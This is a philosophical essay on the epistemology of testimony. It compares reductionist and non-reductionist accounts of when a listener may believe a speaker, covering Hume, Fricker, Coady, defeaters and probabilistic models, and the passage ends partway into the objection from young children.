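# Reductionism and default entitlement in the epistemology of testimony

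## The question: when is someone's word enough?

Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs well founded. The epistemology of testimony deals with beliefs that people take from one another. "Testimony" here means any statement offered to others as true, whether in a friend's gossip, a doctor's diagnosis or a history book, and not just statements made in court. For example, a traveller who has just arrived in an unfamiliar city asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and he tells her that it is three blocks down the road. She has no evidence for or against his reliability. May she believe him?

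The question concerns belief, and she might try the route without believing what she was told, simply because she has no better plan. It also matters little that she can soon check. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) begins with a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. Few listeners would ever check that, but the same question arises about believing her.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that the traveller needs evidence of the stranger's reliability. Non-reductionists, who follow Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe him unless she has a reason not to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Nick Leonard gives each side a principle. Lightly reworded, they are:

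- Positive Reasons: a listener is justified in believing what a speaker says if and only if (a) the listener has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and these reasons do not themselves rest in the end on testimony, and (b) the listener has no undefeated defeater, that is, no standing reason to think the testimony false or unlikely to be true.
- Presumptive Right: a listener is justified in believing what a speaker says if the listener has no undefeated defeater of that kind.

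The non-reductionist principle consists only of clause (b) of the reductionist one, so the dispute is entirely about clause (a). Clause (a) excludes reasons that rest on testimony. A guidebook's assurance that the locals are honest, for example, would not be enough by itself, because the guidebook is also testimony. Reductionists disagree about whether the evidence must concern testimony in general or this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists disagree about what grounds the default. The best-known modern version of it, Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, allows people to accept whatever is intelligible and presented as true unless they have stronger reasons not to.

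### Competence and sincerity

The stranger could mislead the traveller by lying or by being honestly mistaken. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) defines trustworthiness to rule out both. On her account, a speaker is trustworthy with respect to an utterance asserting a proposition P if and only if the utterance is sincere, meaning that she believes what she asserts, and she is competent about P on that occasion. Competence means that if she sincerely asserted P, P would be true.

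These conditions are just strong enough to let a listener infer "it is so" from "he said it". The stranger asserted that the hotel is three blocks away, and he was sincere. He is also competent, which means that if he sincerely asserts this, it is true. So the hotel is three blocks away.

For Fricker, trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker, so that evidence for it stays separate from other evidence about the hotel. She therefore rejects the simpler condition "if he says the hotel is there, it is there". Read as logicians read "if", that sentence is true whenever the hotel is there, so a traveller who could already see the hotel's sign would know it to be true while knowing nothing about the stranger. Her definition also covers one utterance at a time. A habitual liar can be trustworthy in what he says now, and a listener may be able to tell from his voice that he means it. A would-be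 liar who holds the map upside down and accidentally gives the right directions is not trustworthy, although what he says is true.

The traveller may therefore have evidence of one component but not the other. A kindly manner is some evidence that the stranger means what he says, but very little evidence that he knows the streets.

### Defeaters

Suppose the traveller finds a street map that puts the hotel by the river, in the opposite direction. She now has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the statement false. Suppose instead that the stranger adds that he arrived this morning and is guessing. She now has an undercutting defeater, a reason to think the source unreliable. She has no new evidence about where the hotel is, but his statement no longer supports her belief.

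The same distinction applies outside testimony. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and the superintendent tells him that red lamps are shining on them to reveal hairline cracks. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor has lost his reason for thinking so because of what the superintendent told him. Testimony and perception can each take away support for beliefs based on the other.

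Both principles specify *undefeated* defeaters because a defeater can itself be defeated. In a much-used example, a man sees someone he recognises as Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother then tells him that Tom was out of town and that his identical twin was in the library, and the man is no longer justified in blaming Tom. Later he learns that she is a compulsive liar, and his justification returns. He is still right to believe that she made the statement, but it no longer counts against what he saw. The traveller would be in the same position if a passer-by warned her that the stranger misdirects tourists for fun, and she then learned that the passer-by was touting for a rival hotel. Defeat also comes in degrees. A slight hesitation before the stranger points down the road might reduce the traveller's warrant without removing it.

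Reasons that a listener ought to have but lacks are harder to deal with. Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, separates psychological defeaters, doubts the listener has, from normative defeaters, doubts the listener ought to have given the evidence. Mona Simion's *Defeat* gives two cases. Bill, a sexist scientist, stops listening whenever women talk about science, so he misses a colleague's conclusive evidence that his experiment was flawed. Dr Jones has given up reading about his field and still believes that stress causes stomach ulcers, long after the bacterial cause became common knowledge. Neither man has any doubts, but Simion takes neither to be justified.

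Philosophers disagree about how to explain such verdicts. Graham and Jack Lyons, whose account Simion criticises, tie warrant to states the person is already in. They have a good reason, since an unopened encyclopaedia nearby should not give anyone warrant for everything printed in it. But Bill has registered nothing, so on their account, Simion argues, he stays justified. She proposes instead that defeaters are facts that a person is in a position to know and that make the belief less probable on the person's evidence. Suppose the traveller has an unread message on her phone saying that the hotel moved last month. Whether she loses the right to believe the stranger depends on how broadly we read "ought to have" and "in a position to know". The cases of Bill and Jones do not settle that, because she has neither refused to listen to anyone nor neglected a professional duty.

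A related dispute concerns unjustified doubts. Alvin Plantinga holds that even an irrational belief can defeat a rational one. If a cognitive disorder makes someone believe that his head is made of glass, he can no longer rationally believe that he is flesh and bone. Simion holds that an unjustified belief can destroy another belief but not its justification. If the traveller distrusts the stranger out of prejudice, then on Simion's account she is still justified in believing him but doesn't believe him. On Plantinga's account, the prejudice itself would make it irrational for her to believe him.

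### Warrant, justification and entitlement

"Warrant" is the general word for whatever makes a belief well founded, whether or not the believer can state it. Burge's *Entitlement* divides warrant into two kinds: "Justification is warrant through reason. Entitlement is warrant without reason." His main example of entitlement is perception. Someone who sees a red ball on a table and believes it is there does not normally argue from premises about the quality of her eyesight, and her belief is well founded without them.

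Two travellers who ask a stranger the way to their hotel can illustrate the difference between justification and entitlement. One reasons that people usually know their own neighbourhood, that this man seems to live here and that he gains nothing by lying, and she concludes that the hotel is three blocks away, as he says. If her warrant comes from that reasoning, it is a justification. The other takes the stranger's word without such reasoning. If she has any warrant, it is an entitlement, and non-reductionists hold that she has one. Reasons can still defeat that entitlement, even though it does not rest on them. Graham and Pedersen (2020) explain in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* that Burge's original wording separates the two kinds of warrant by whether a reason accessible to the believer played a part in forming the belief.

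Philosophers use these terms differently. Leonard uses "justified", "warranted" and "entitled" interchangeably, so "justified" in the two principles covers entitlement as well. If it had Burge's narrow sense, Presumptive Right would credit the traveller with reasons, which its defenders think she doesn't need. Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, points out that Plantinga reserves "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge, so that no false belief could have it. In Burge's sense, a false belief can be warranted. A traveller who believes an honest, well-informed local who makes a rare mistake may be warranted and still end up in the wrong street. Even a true and warranted belief may fall short of knowledge. In Burge's example, someone knows that nine-tenths of the balls in a set are red. Before a blind draw, she is warranted in believing that the first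 ball will be red, but she doesn't know that it will be, even if her belief is true.

### Where the two sides part

Reductionists accept that people can learn from others' testimony. Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony. Axel Gelfert quotes this remark in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) and says the debate is about the "how" and "when" of learning from others. Fricker rejects the presumptive right, but holds that any theory of testimony must allow that people gain knowledge from what others tell them.

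Reductionists and non-reductionists also agree about defeaters. If the traveller has good evidence that the stranger is reliable and nothing counts against him, both sides let her believe him. If she has an undefeated defeater, both say she should not take his word, whatever her other evidence about him. The two sides disagree only when she has neither evidence of his reliability nor a defeater. Graham therefore observes in *What's Wrong With Testimony?* that listing the many occasions on which people have grounds for distrust does nothing to support reductionism, because non-reductionists expect those occasions too.

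Intuition does not settle the remaining case. Believing the stranger's directions to the hotel seems fine, but believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, another example in Leonard's entry, seems careless, even though the reader may have no more reason to doubt the blogger than the traveller has to doubt the stranger.

Some reductionists argue that the non-reductionist position is unstable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* adapts the argument from Laurence BonJour, who imagined a man whose clairvoyance is in fact reliable. If the man has strong evidence that a particular vision is false, or that his power is unreliable, he should not believe the vision. BonJour thinks he also should not believe it if he merely lacks evidence that the power works. On the adapted argument, anyone who accepts that defeaters cancel trust in a stranger's word should,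 to be consistent, accept that a lack of supporting evidence cancels it too.

Non-reductionists reply that the cases differ. Michael Bergmann finds it obvious that defeaters matter, but not at all obvious that a believer must be aware of the source's reliability. Green adds an analogy from fraud law, where a victim can claim "justified reliance" without having had evidence that the fraudster was reliable, but not if they had reason to doubt him. The analogy is good evidence that the halfway position is coherent, since courts manage to apply it. It is weaker evidence that the position is right about belief, because the law has its own reasons for not letting a fraudster argue that the victim should have checked.

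Much depends on what counts as a defeater. Bergmann recognises a "no-reason defeater", which a person acquires when she realises that she has no reason for a belief of a kind that needs one. A reductionist could say that the traveller has such a defeater, but this assumes that beliefs taken from strangers need a reason, which non-reductionists deny. Fricker brings out a similar point about how strong a defeater must be. The right to trust is generous if only strong evidence of untrustworthiness can cancel it, and much more limited if anything that raises a question about the speaker can. Suppose the stranger is carrying a suitcase. That is hardly strong evidence that he is wrong about the hotel, but it raises the question whether he knows the city, so two non-reductionists could disagree about whether the traveller may still take his word.

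### Whether the speaker must know

A separate question is whether the stranger must know where the hotel is for the traveller to come to know it from him. Many philosophers think he must, by analogy with memory. A person cannot know something by remembering it if she never knew it before, and on this view testimony likewise passes on knowledge without creating any.

The standard counterexample, which Leonard takes from Jennifer Lackey, is a creationist teacher. Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She teaches her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. They seem to come to know something that she does not know, because she does not believe it. Stella is not trustworthy by Fricker's definition, since she does not believe what she asserts, but the textbooks make her a dependable source for the class. Defenders of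 the analogy with memory can instead claim only that someone at the start of the chain must know, in this case the biologists behind the textbooks. Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to that claim too.

A philosopher's answer to this question does not determine whether they think a listener needs a speaker who knows. Burge, a non-reductionist, and Jonathan Adler, a reductionist, both accept that requirement. Graham agrees with Burge about default entitlement but has offered schoolteacher cases of his own against the requirement.

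## Inferring reliability from experience: Hume and global reductionism

To justify the traveller's belief in what the stranger says, a reductionist has to show that she has evidence of his reliability. She knows nothing about him, but she has heard many other people make statements and has often seen for herself whether they were right. Hume thought that this kind of experience is the only good reason anyone has for trusting testimony. Global reductionism builds on this idea by requiring a listener to have positive reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable.

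### Hume's inference

Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), mainly wants to show that testimony could hardly ever establish a miracle, but first he has to explain why it ever establishes anything. He starts from the principle that nobody can discover by thought alone that one thing goes with another. People expect a flame to be hot because they have always found flames hot. Statements and facts are no exception. We trust witnesses, he writes, "because we are accustomed to find a conformity" between testimony and reality. Applied to the traveller, the inference is:

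1. In past experience, reports have usually matched the facts.
2. The stranger reports that the hotel is three blocks down the road.
3. So the hotel is probably three blocks down the road.

The conclusion is only probable, and Hume thinks the strength of the belief should match the record behind it. He says that a hundred observations on one side and fifty on the other leave us in doubt, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. The record also includes our experience that people mostly have decent memories, tend to tell the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. Hume thinks that if we had not found this out, we would have no confidence in testimony.

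Some kinds of report have proved less reliable than others. Hume's example is country gossip about marriages. If two young people of similar rank meet twice, the whole neighbourhood pairs them off, so sensible people ignore such news until they have better evidence. He also says we should trust witnesses less when, for example, they contradict one another, have something to gain, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. If the reported event is unusual, our experience of the world also counts against the report. Hume defends an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. The accounts were true, but the prince was right to ask for very strong testimony because he had never seen anything like frost.

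Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, says that Hume gives no theory of testimony, because most of his remarks on it come from an essay about something else. Alvin Goldman likewise counts Hume among a handful of earlier philosophers who discussed the subject briefly. By contrast, C. A. J. Coady, whose 1973 article introduced the terms "reductionism" and "anti-reductionism" to the debate, treats Hume as having a sustained account and attacks it at length in his book *Testimony* (1992).

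On Coady's reading of Hume, the listener assigns a report to a type, recalls that reports of this type have usually been true, and infers that this one is too. Faulkner thinks Hume had a less mechanical process in mind. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume calls credulity a universal human weakness and says that only our experience of human nature assures us that people are truthful. Faulkner takes him to mean that we use this experience to judge the individual speaker. A tourist who asks a passer-by the way to the cathedral notices that she seems at home there, is in no hurry, repeats the directions and smiles as she leaves. These details matter more to him than any statistic about directions. Broad (1917) had also read Hume as relying on long experience of people who have no special motive to lie. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* rejects Coady's claim that Hume founded the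 view that each of us must check other people's reports by our own perception.

Hume's text supports both readings to some extent. He writes of matching kinds of report with kinds of fact, as Coady says, but also of shame and honesty. Faulkner admits that Hume names signs that reduce trust but none that support it, and that he doesn't clearly separate how people come to believe testimony from when they should. If Faulkner is right, Hume is closer than his reputation suggests to local reductionism, on which a hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. The global reductionism that philosophers now discuss is simpler than either reading. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the hearer reasons that a friend says he got a puppy, that most people say true things, and that he therefore got a puppy.

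### Counting checked reports

Hume's only arithmetical instruction is to subtract the smaller number of observations from the larger. Taken literally, this gives the wrong result, because a hundred true reports and fifty false ones leave a balance of fifty, and so do fifty true reports and no false ones, though the second record is much better.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace supplied a better rule. If the traveller has checked n reports and found them all true, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is true. That is 0.5 if she has checked none, 0.9 after 8 and 0.99 after 98. If only s of the n reports were true, the probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Hume's example of a hundred against fifty then gives about 0.66, and his example of a hundred against one gives about 0.98.

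The rule follows from treating the proportion of true reports as an unknown number p. Before she checks anything, the traveller regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the proportion is p, the chance that n reports in a row are all true is pⁿ, so each true report shifts weight towards the higher values. The probability that the next report is true is the average of p under the new weights:

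∫pⁿ⁺¹dp ÷ ∫pⁿdp = 1/(n + 2) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the proportion p stays the same over time and that, given p, the truth of one report does not affect the chance that another is true. It also assumes that the traveller's checks are accurate and that the next report comes from the same population as the ones she checked.

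The rule also assumes, generously, that the stranger's directions have a 0.5 probability of being right before the traveller has checked any reports. If the hotel could be in any of twenty places, someone pointing at random would be right only one time in twenty. A strict reductionist could ask what entitles her to start at 0.5. If she began by expecting most reports to be false, she would need a longer record to reach 0.9.

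The formula does not include the total number of reports in the world, and eight checks give 0.9 whether people make a thousand statements a day or a billion. So a small sample is not a problem if it is representative. But the reports people check for themselves are mostly about things close at hand, like whether it is raining or where someone left the keys.

### Whose experience?

Coady argues that neither everyone's experience nor the listener's alone can support the first step of Hume's inference.

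Hume often writes as if the experience that supports testimony were everyone's, not just the hearer's own. He says that nobody has seen a dead man come to life "in any age or country". He could not have observed every age and country himself, so he must have relied on other people's reports. But if a hearer knows that testimony is reliable only because others have told her how well it matched the facts, she is using testimony to support testimony. If she uses Bill's word to check Alice's, she then needs Carly's to check Bill's, and she either goes on for ever or comes back to Alice. The problem is easy to miss in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the Humean argument. One premise says that people like the speaker have been reliable in telling "me, or other people" similar things, so it relies on other people's experience as well as the hearer's own.

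If the traveller may use only her own experience, the argument is no longer circular, but she has too little evidence. Coady points out that many people have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood or surveyed the geography they take for granted. Most have never made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant. For whole subjects, n in Laplace's rule is zero. She also cannot rely on the generalisation that doctors are usually right about medicine, since she has to take somebody's word for who is a doctor.

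In *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Lipton (1998) concedes the point about Hume's use of "experience". He thinks that human beings could not justify everything they accept in the way Hume wanted, though he can imagine a community cautious enough, or good enough at first-hand observation, to do so.

One reply is that the traveller does not need to have checked reports on every subject, because she knows what people are like. She knows that liars risk their reputations and that experts risk even more. This reply fits Faulkner's reading of Hume, but it faces the same dilemma. The traveller has seen a few people blush when caught lying, but most of what she knows about human nature and society, including what happens to a doctor who makes things up, came from other people.

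Lipton considers another way out, in which trust spreads outwards like the sections of a telescope. The traveller begins by checking her acquaintances' reports against what she sees herself. Once she has found them reliable, she can also rely on their judgement about whom to believe, and so come to trust people she has never met. She never assumes that testimony in general is reliable, but Lipton finds the inference precarious because a few direct checks have to support an enormous number of beliefs. For example, if each person in a chain passes on a report correctly nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the report gets through three people intact about 73% of the time and through seven less than half the time. A friend's record as an eyewitness also would not reveal whether he is a good judge of rumours.

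### Testing testimony as a hypothesis

In *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, Shogenji (2006) gives the most direct defence of global reductionism. He accepts that the traveller may use only her own perception and memory, but thinks these give her much more evidence than Coady allows.

Shogenji's central idea is that a person can test whether testimony is generally credible without first assuming that it is. Suppose she hears that it is snowing in Maine. She could go there to check, or she could look for snow on the roof of a train arriving from Maine. An opponent will object that she knows where the train came from only because someone told her that southbound trains usually come from Maine, so the check itself relies on testimony.

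He replies by separating the fact that someone said something from the truth of what they said. The traveller heard people say that it was snowing in Maine and that southbound trains come from Maine, so she knows without relying on testimony that they said these things. She then considers the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible. If it is, both statements are probably true, so the roof will probably be white. Without that hypothesis, she has no particular reason to expect snow on it. If she sees snow there, the hypothesis becomes more probable, and she can conclude this without assuming that either statement is true.

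The evidence could build up quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that testimony is generally credible, and that the chance of a white roof is 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it is not. Seeing the snow raises her probability to 0.8. A second independent observation of the same strength would raise it to 0.94, and a third to about 0.98.

She doesn't have to set out to test anyone. People constantly form expectations that depend partly on what others have told them, about when shops open or which bus goes to the station, and most of these expectations turn out right. Each success gives the hypothesis what Shogenji calls tacit confirmation. He adds that the process starts in early childhood. A learner who works out that "amer" means bitter does so by hearing speakers use the word when they taste things that she finds bitter too, and these observations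 support both her translation and the speakers' credibility. (Coady draws the opposite lesson from the link between truth and understanding, and a later section takes up his argument.)

This is a good answer to the charge of circularity. It also weakens the small-sample objection, because Coady counted only the reports that people can check directly. Someone who has never examined the circulation of the blood can still notice that the tablets did what the doctor said they would.

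Shogenji acknowledges, however, that his defence is limited. He argues that trust in testimony is justifiable from the listener's own evidence, even if she could not carry out the reasoning. A reductionist who requires the traveller to have done the reasoning, or at least to be able to do it, would need to show more than this.

### One reliability or many?

Shogenji defends a single hypothesis about all testimony, but Fricker doubts that such a hypothesis is worth having. She agrees with Coady that no one could establish the reliability of all testimony without relying on testimony, since children acquire their language and their picture of the world partly by simply trusting what others tell them. But she also thinks that measuring the overall reliability of testimony would teach us little, even if we could freely use other people's reports to do it. Testimony, she writes, "is not a unitary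 category" with respect to how likely speakers are to be right. People are usually right about what they had for breakfast and much less often right about difficult or emotional subjects.

Suppose the traveller has checked 100 statements by friends. All 90 about their own taste in music were true, but only five of the ten about politics were. If she puts the 100 together, Laplace's rule gives the next statement a probability of about 0.94. If she keeps the subjects apart, it gives about 0.99 for music and 0.5 for politics. The combined figure is a little too low for music and far too high for politics.

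Hume can reply that he never meant to treat all reports as one type, as his remarks about marriage gossip show. But dividing them makes the samples smaller. If the traveller's 98 successful checks cover 14 subjects equally, she has seven for each, and the probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.89. For a subject she has never checked, it goes back to 0.5. So a Humean who avoids Fricker's objection by dividing testimony more finely faces Coady's small-sample objection again. Coady adds that the same statement belongs to many types at once. A report about a disease in Peru is both medical and geographical, and the records for the two types may differ. Lipton gives this point less weight because the same difficulty arises for all reasoning from past cases.

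Shogenji's argument does not remove the mixed-category objection either. The snow on the train supports the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, but it equally supports the narrower hypothesis that people are credible about weather and trains. The traveller did not rely on anything historians say about ancient Rome when she expected a white roof. Tacit confirmation extends to many subjects, including medicine whenever a treatment works, but not to all of them, because hardly anything she will ever observe depends on who won a particular battle in antiquity.

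Lipton avoids a single overall figure by giving up Hume's method of counting. He distinguishes two kinds of reductionism. A premise-reductive account would justify every belief taken from testimony using only premises that do not come from testimony. A rule-reductive account claims only that we reason about testimony by the same rules as about everything else. Lipton thinks Coady has defeated the first, and he defends the second by appeal to inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to infer an illness from its symptoms. On his account, the listener believes a statement when its truth is part of the best explanation of why the speaker made it.

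Gilbert Harman, quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, describes this as two inferences. The traveller first infers that the stranger gives these directions because he believes them, not because he is joking or has muddled left and right. She then infers that he believes them because he has seen the hotel there. The first inference concerns his sincerity and the second his competence. In Lipton's own example, a ticket-seller says that a return to Sheffield costs thirty-six pounds. Lipton believes her at once, but would not have if she had said thirty-six pence or thirty-six thousand pounds, so even his quick acceptance depends on how well her answer fits what he already knows.

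This approach deals well with the variety of testimony, because the listener asks why this person said this thing, and the answer can be different for a claim about breakfast and a claim about politics. It can also explain why familiar signs of reliability sometimes mislead. For example, agreement between witnesses usually counts in their favour, but not when the best explanation is that they planned their story together.

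But Lipton's account does not answer Coady's dilemma on Hume's terms. Coady objects that the knowledge we use to judge explanations comes largely from testimony. Lipton agrees, but replies that this matters only for the premise-reductive project, which he has abandoned. His knowledge of rail fares may come from other people without coming from this ticket-seller, so using it to judge her answer need not be circular. Still, the Positive Reasons principle requires reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and Lipton's reasons do rest on it. The Stanford entry lists him among the reductionists, but by that principle he is a reductionist only about the rules of reasoning.

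Goldman's account, in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), replaces counting with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. As Olsson, in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, explains, Goldman's book judges social practices by how far they help people gain true beliefs and avoid false ones. Faulkner notes that David Owen had already used the theorem to represent the way Hume balances a witness against an unlikely event. If h is the claim and t is the fact that someone asserts it, then

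P(h | t) = P(h) × P(t | h) ÷ [P(h) × P(t | h) + P(not-h) × P(t | not-h)].

Suppose the traveller initially gives the hotel a 0.2 chance of being three blocks down the road. She thinks the stranger would say it was there with probability 0.8 if it were and 0.05 if it were not. After he says so, the probability rises to 0.8. If he had instead told her something with an initial probability of 0.001, and the other two figures were the same, the probability would have risen to less than 0.02. This difference illustrates Hume's point about the Indian prince.

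The mixed nature of testimony is no obstacle, since the listener can use different figures for each speaker and subject. Goldman also claims that a person who starts with accurate estimates of how reliable the evidence is, and updates on them in this way, is objectively likely to end up closer to the truth. Fallis (2002), in *Goldman on probabilistic inference*, replies that accurate estimates are harder to get than this suggests, and that being likely to end up closer to the truth, in Goldman's sense, is less valuable than it sounds.

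The first of these criticisms matters more here. Coady asked how the traveller could know how reliable people are, and she needs figures for their reliability before she can apply Bayes's theorem. The theorem works equally well whether those figures come from her own experience, a guidebook or a default assumption in the stranger's favour. This may be why the Stanford entry cites Goldman's book as help for reductionists but also lists Goldman among the non-reductionists.

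## Judging the particular speaker: local reductionism

Local reductionists set aside the question of whether testimony in general is reliable. They ask instead whether the traveller has reasons to trust this stranger, on this occasion, about the way to her hotel. Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* is the best-known version of the view. She begins with an argument that she thinks has misled her opponents:

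1. People often gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Listeners generally cannot confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people can gain knowledge from testimony only if they have a right to presume that speakers are trustworthy.
4. So they have such a right.

Fricker accepts the first premise and rejects the second. She thinks the second looks plausible only because people confuse it with Coady's point about testimony in general. She grants Coady's point but thinks the traveller can ignore it. Even if most statements are true, something about the situation might make this one doubtful. The traveller can also have good grounds for trusting a particular statement without any view about the rest. Fricker claims only that listeners can often get enough evidence about the particular speaker. She admits that sometimes they can't, and in those cases a reductionist denies that they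 may believe what they hear.

The evidence can include other people's testimony, but it must be independent of this speaker's word. A guidebook's remark that the shopkeepers know their district well could help the traveller judge a shopkeeper. Fricker defends this by appealing to coherentism, the view that people justify a belief by how well it fits with their other beliefs, not by tracing it back to a foundation outside them. She sees no point in rebuilding a person's whole picture of the world without help from others.

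This avoids the circularity that Coady found in Hume. But like Lipton's account, it does not satisfy the Positive Reasons principle, because most of what the traveller knows about cities, shopkeepers and hotels rests partly on testimony.

### Explaining why the speaker said it

Fricker's assessment starts once the listener has understood what the speaker is asserting. By then the traveller has already done some interpreting, since she has taken the stranger's words as an answer to her question and so supposes that his beliefs and aims led him to give it. Fricker wants her to do "a bit more of the same" and, as on Lipton's account, work out why he said this. Perhaps he wants to help and walks past the hotel every day, or he wants to get rid of her and is pointing at random. Once she has settled on an explanation, she has also judged his sincerity and competence.

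A speaker's track record can help, but Fricker thinks an explanation of why the speaker is or isn't reliable is better evidence. She mentions Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects its feeder to bring food every morning until the feeder kills it. A chicken that understood why it was being fed would have been less confident that the feeding would continue. A poor track record can also mislead, since a notoriously inaccurate person is still likely to be right about whether she has a headache.

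The hardest cases are when a reliable person says something incredible. If a sensible friend reports seeing flying saucers, she may be joking, she may have been tricked or gone mad, or she may really have seen them. Fricker recommends judging the friend's trustworthiness by what the listener knew before she spoke, and then weighing it against the evidence about flying saucers.

### Default settings within the assessment

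Fricker allows the traveller to assume the stranger is sincere, as long as she watches for signs that he is not and notices none. Fricker thinks that few people are expert liars and that tone of voice or manner therefore very often gives a liar away.

Honest mistakes are harder to notice, because a mistaken person sounds just like someone who is right. Fricker therefore allows listeners to assume by default that a speaker is competent only on subjects people are nearly always right about. Her examples are familiar objects in front of the speaker, recent events such as breakfast, and basic facts about the speaker's life, such as name, workplace and tastes. On other subjects, the listener needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities or circumstances.

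The stranger who says she grew up in Spokane is clearly within the default, but the one who gives directions is a borderline case. If he lives on that street, the location of a hotel three blocks away is close to being a basic fact about his life, but if he is visiting, it is not. Fricker leaves the exact boundary open. On her account, the traveller probably needs some sign that the stranger is local, but no special evidence that he is honest.

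These defaults differ from the presumptive right, though the two may look alike. Non-reductionists, as Fricker understands them, excuse the listener from assessing the speaker at all, while her defaults guide that assessment. If two travellers hear the same directions, see the same friendly face and form the same belief, but only one of them would have noticed a smirk, then on Fricker's account only that traveller is justified.

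Fricker thinks the defaults are legitimate because nearly all statements that seem sincere are sincere, and people rarely get everyday matters wrong. An opponent might say that these facts are guaranteed, because nobody could count as having beliefs or making assertions unless interpreters generally took them to be sincere and right. Fricker replies that any such guarantee sets only a low minimum. A community could contain far more lying than ours and still have a language. Listeners there would not be entitled to the same defaults, and they would learn less from one another.

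She also thinks a fuller account would have to include the consequences of being wrong. If the traveller only wants to drop off her bags, the stranger's word may be enough, but if she has to find a hospital, she has reason to ask someone else as well.

### Assessment without noticing it

Most people do not seem to assess strangers before believing them, but Fricker says that they usually do so without being aware of it. Someone may register a hesitation or an odd smile and come away distrusting the speaker without knowing why. Fricker thinks a person must be able to defend a belief in order to know it, so she has to explain how an unconscious assessment can provide a defence. According to her, the listener need not list the cues. The listener need only be able to say that the speaker "seemed perfectly normal", or that she can tell about this sort of thing.

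Gelfert (2019), in *Beyond the 'Null Setting'*, raises two objections. First, critical judgement requires standards that the person can examine, and nobody can examine a process that is entirely unconscious. Second, Fricker treats perception as a direct source of knowledge and testimony as an inferential one, but perception also involves a great deal of unconscious processing. If such processing makes a belief inferential, perceptual beliefs are inferential too, and reductionists lose a reason for treating testimony differently.

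Fricker can partly answer the first objection, since a listener can cite their own ability to judge people. But this defence works only if the listener has that ability, and psychologists have tested whether people do.

### How much the traveller knows about the stranger

Critics of local reductionism often use the case of the traveller against it. The traveller knows almost nothing about the man she has stopped, and little about whether people in this city answer such questions honestly, yet she seems justified in believing him. If so, a listener can be justified without the reasons that reductionists require.

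Coady gives a similar example in *Testimony*. He cannot find his telephone bill, so he rings the company, and an anonymous voice tells him that he owes $165 by 15 June. He believes it without thinking about the speaker's reliability, and he takes this to show that people normally accept testimony directly. He adds that nothing about the answers was hesitant or suspicious. In *Critical notice*, her review of the book, Fricker (1995) reads that remark as evidence for her own view, because he could know that nothing was suspicious only if he had been monitoring the speaker.

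Tim Kenyon (2013) thinks both of them overlook most of the evidence. As Gelfert reports, Kenyon points out that Coady rang the telephone company about his bill rather than asking just anyone. The speaker's working there matters far more than the speaker's name. Gelfert adds details that Coady left out. Coady would have looked up the customer service number, perhaps chosen the billing option, and given his account details. Everything that made this a sensible number to ring is also evidence that the answer is right.

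The traveller has evidence of the same kind, though less of it. She chose whom to ask, and she asked about something nearby that a local would probably know. She can also see whether the person she asks is carrying a suitcase or studying a map. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that someone asking for directions soon recognises whether the speaker is native to the area. In *On the Rationality of Our Response to Testimony*, Faulkner generalises this point. He argues that people usually do have reasons for accepting what they hear, because background beliefs about the kind of testimony, the situation, the speaker's character and the claim itself guide their responses.

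Jonathan Adler described a "null setting" to isolate testimony from this other evidence. In it, a stranger makes a brief assertion that nobody else confirms, and the listener's belief continues to depend on that assertion. The stranger is not known to be an expert and is under no professional or institutional pressure to be accurate. Coady's example does not meet these conditions, because the speaker is an employee answering a billing enquiry. A stranger giving directions comes closer to meeting them than almost any other real case.

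Suppose we take away more of the context, so that the traveller finds a typed note on a bench saying that her hotel is three blocks down the road. She cannot see who wrote it, and she did not ask for it. It is much less obvious that she may believe the note. This is a problem for the objection, because her belief seems clearly justified only when the case includes details that could serve as reasons. Fricker herself calls her intuitions about testimony "wildly volatile", and Gelfert thinks such cases cannot settle the dispute, since readers fill in the missing details from their own experience and outlook.

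Kenyon's reply is therefore good evidence that the traveller has reasons for her belief. It is less clear that those reasons are strong enough to justify it without a default entitlement. A non-reductionist can accept everything Kenyon says about context and hold that the context only adds to an entitlement the traveller already had.

### Children

Small children are a harder case. A mother tells her three-year-old son that his grandmother was born in Leeds, and he believes her. He seems to have learned something, but he has had little opportunity to find out whether what his mother says is generally true. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits this objection to Robert Audi and notes that it also applies to global reductionism.

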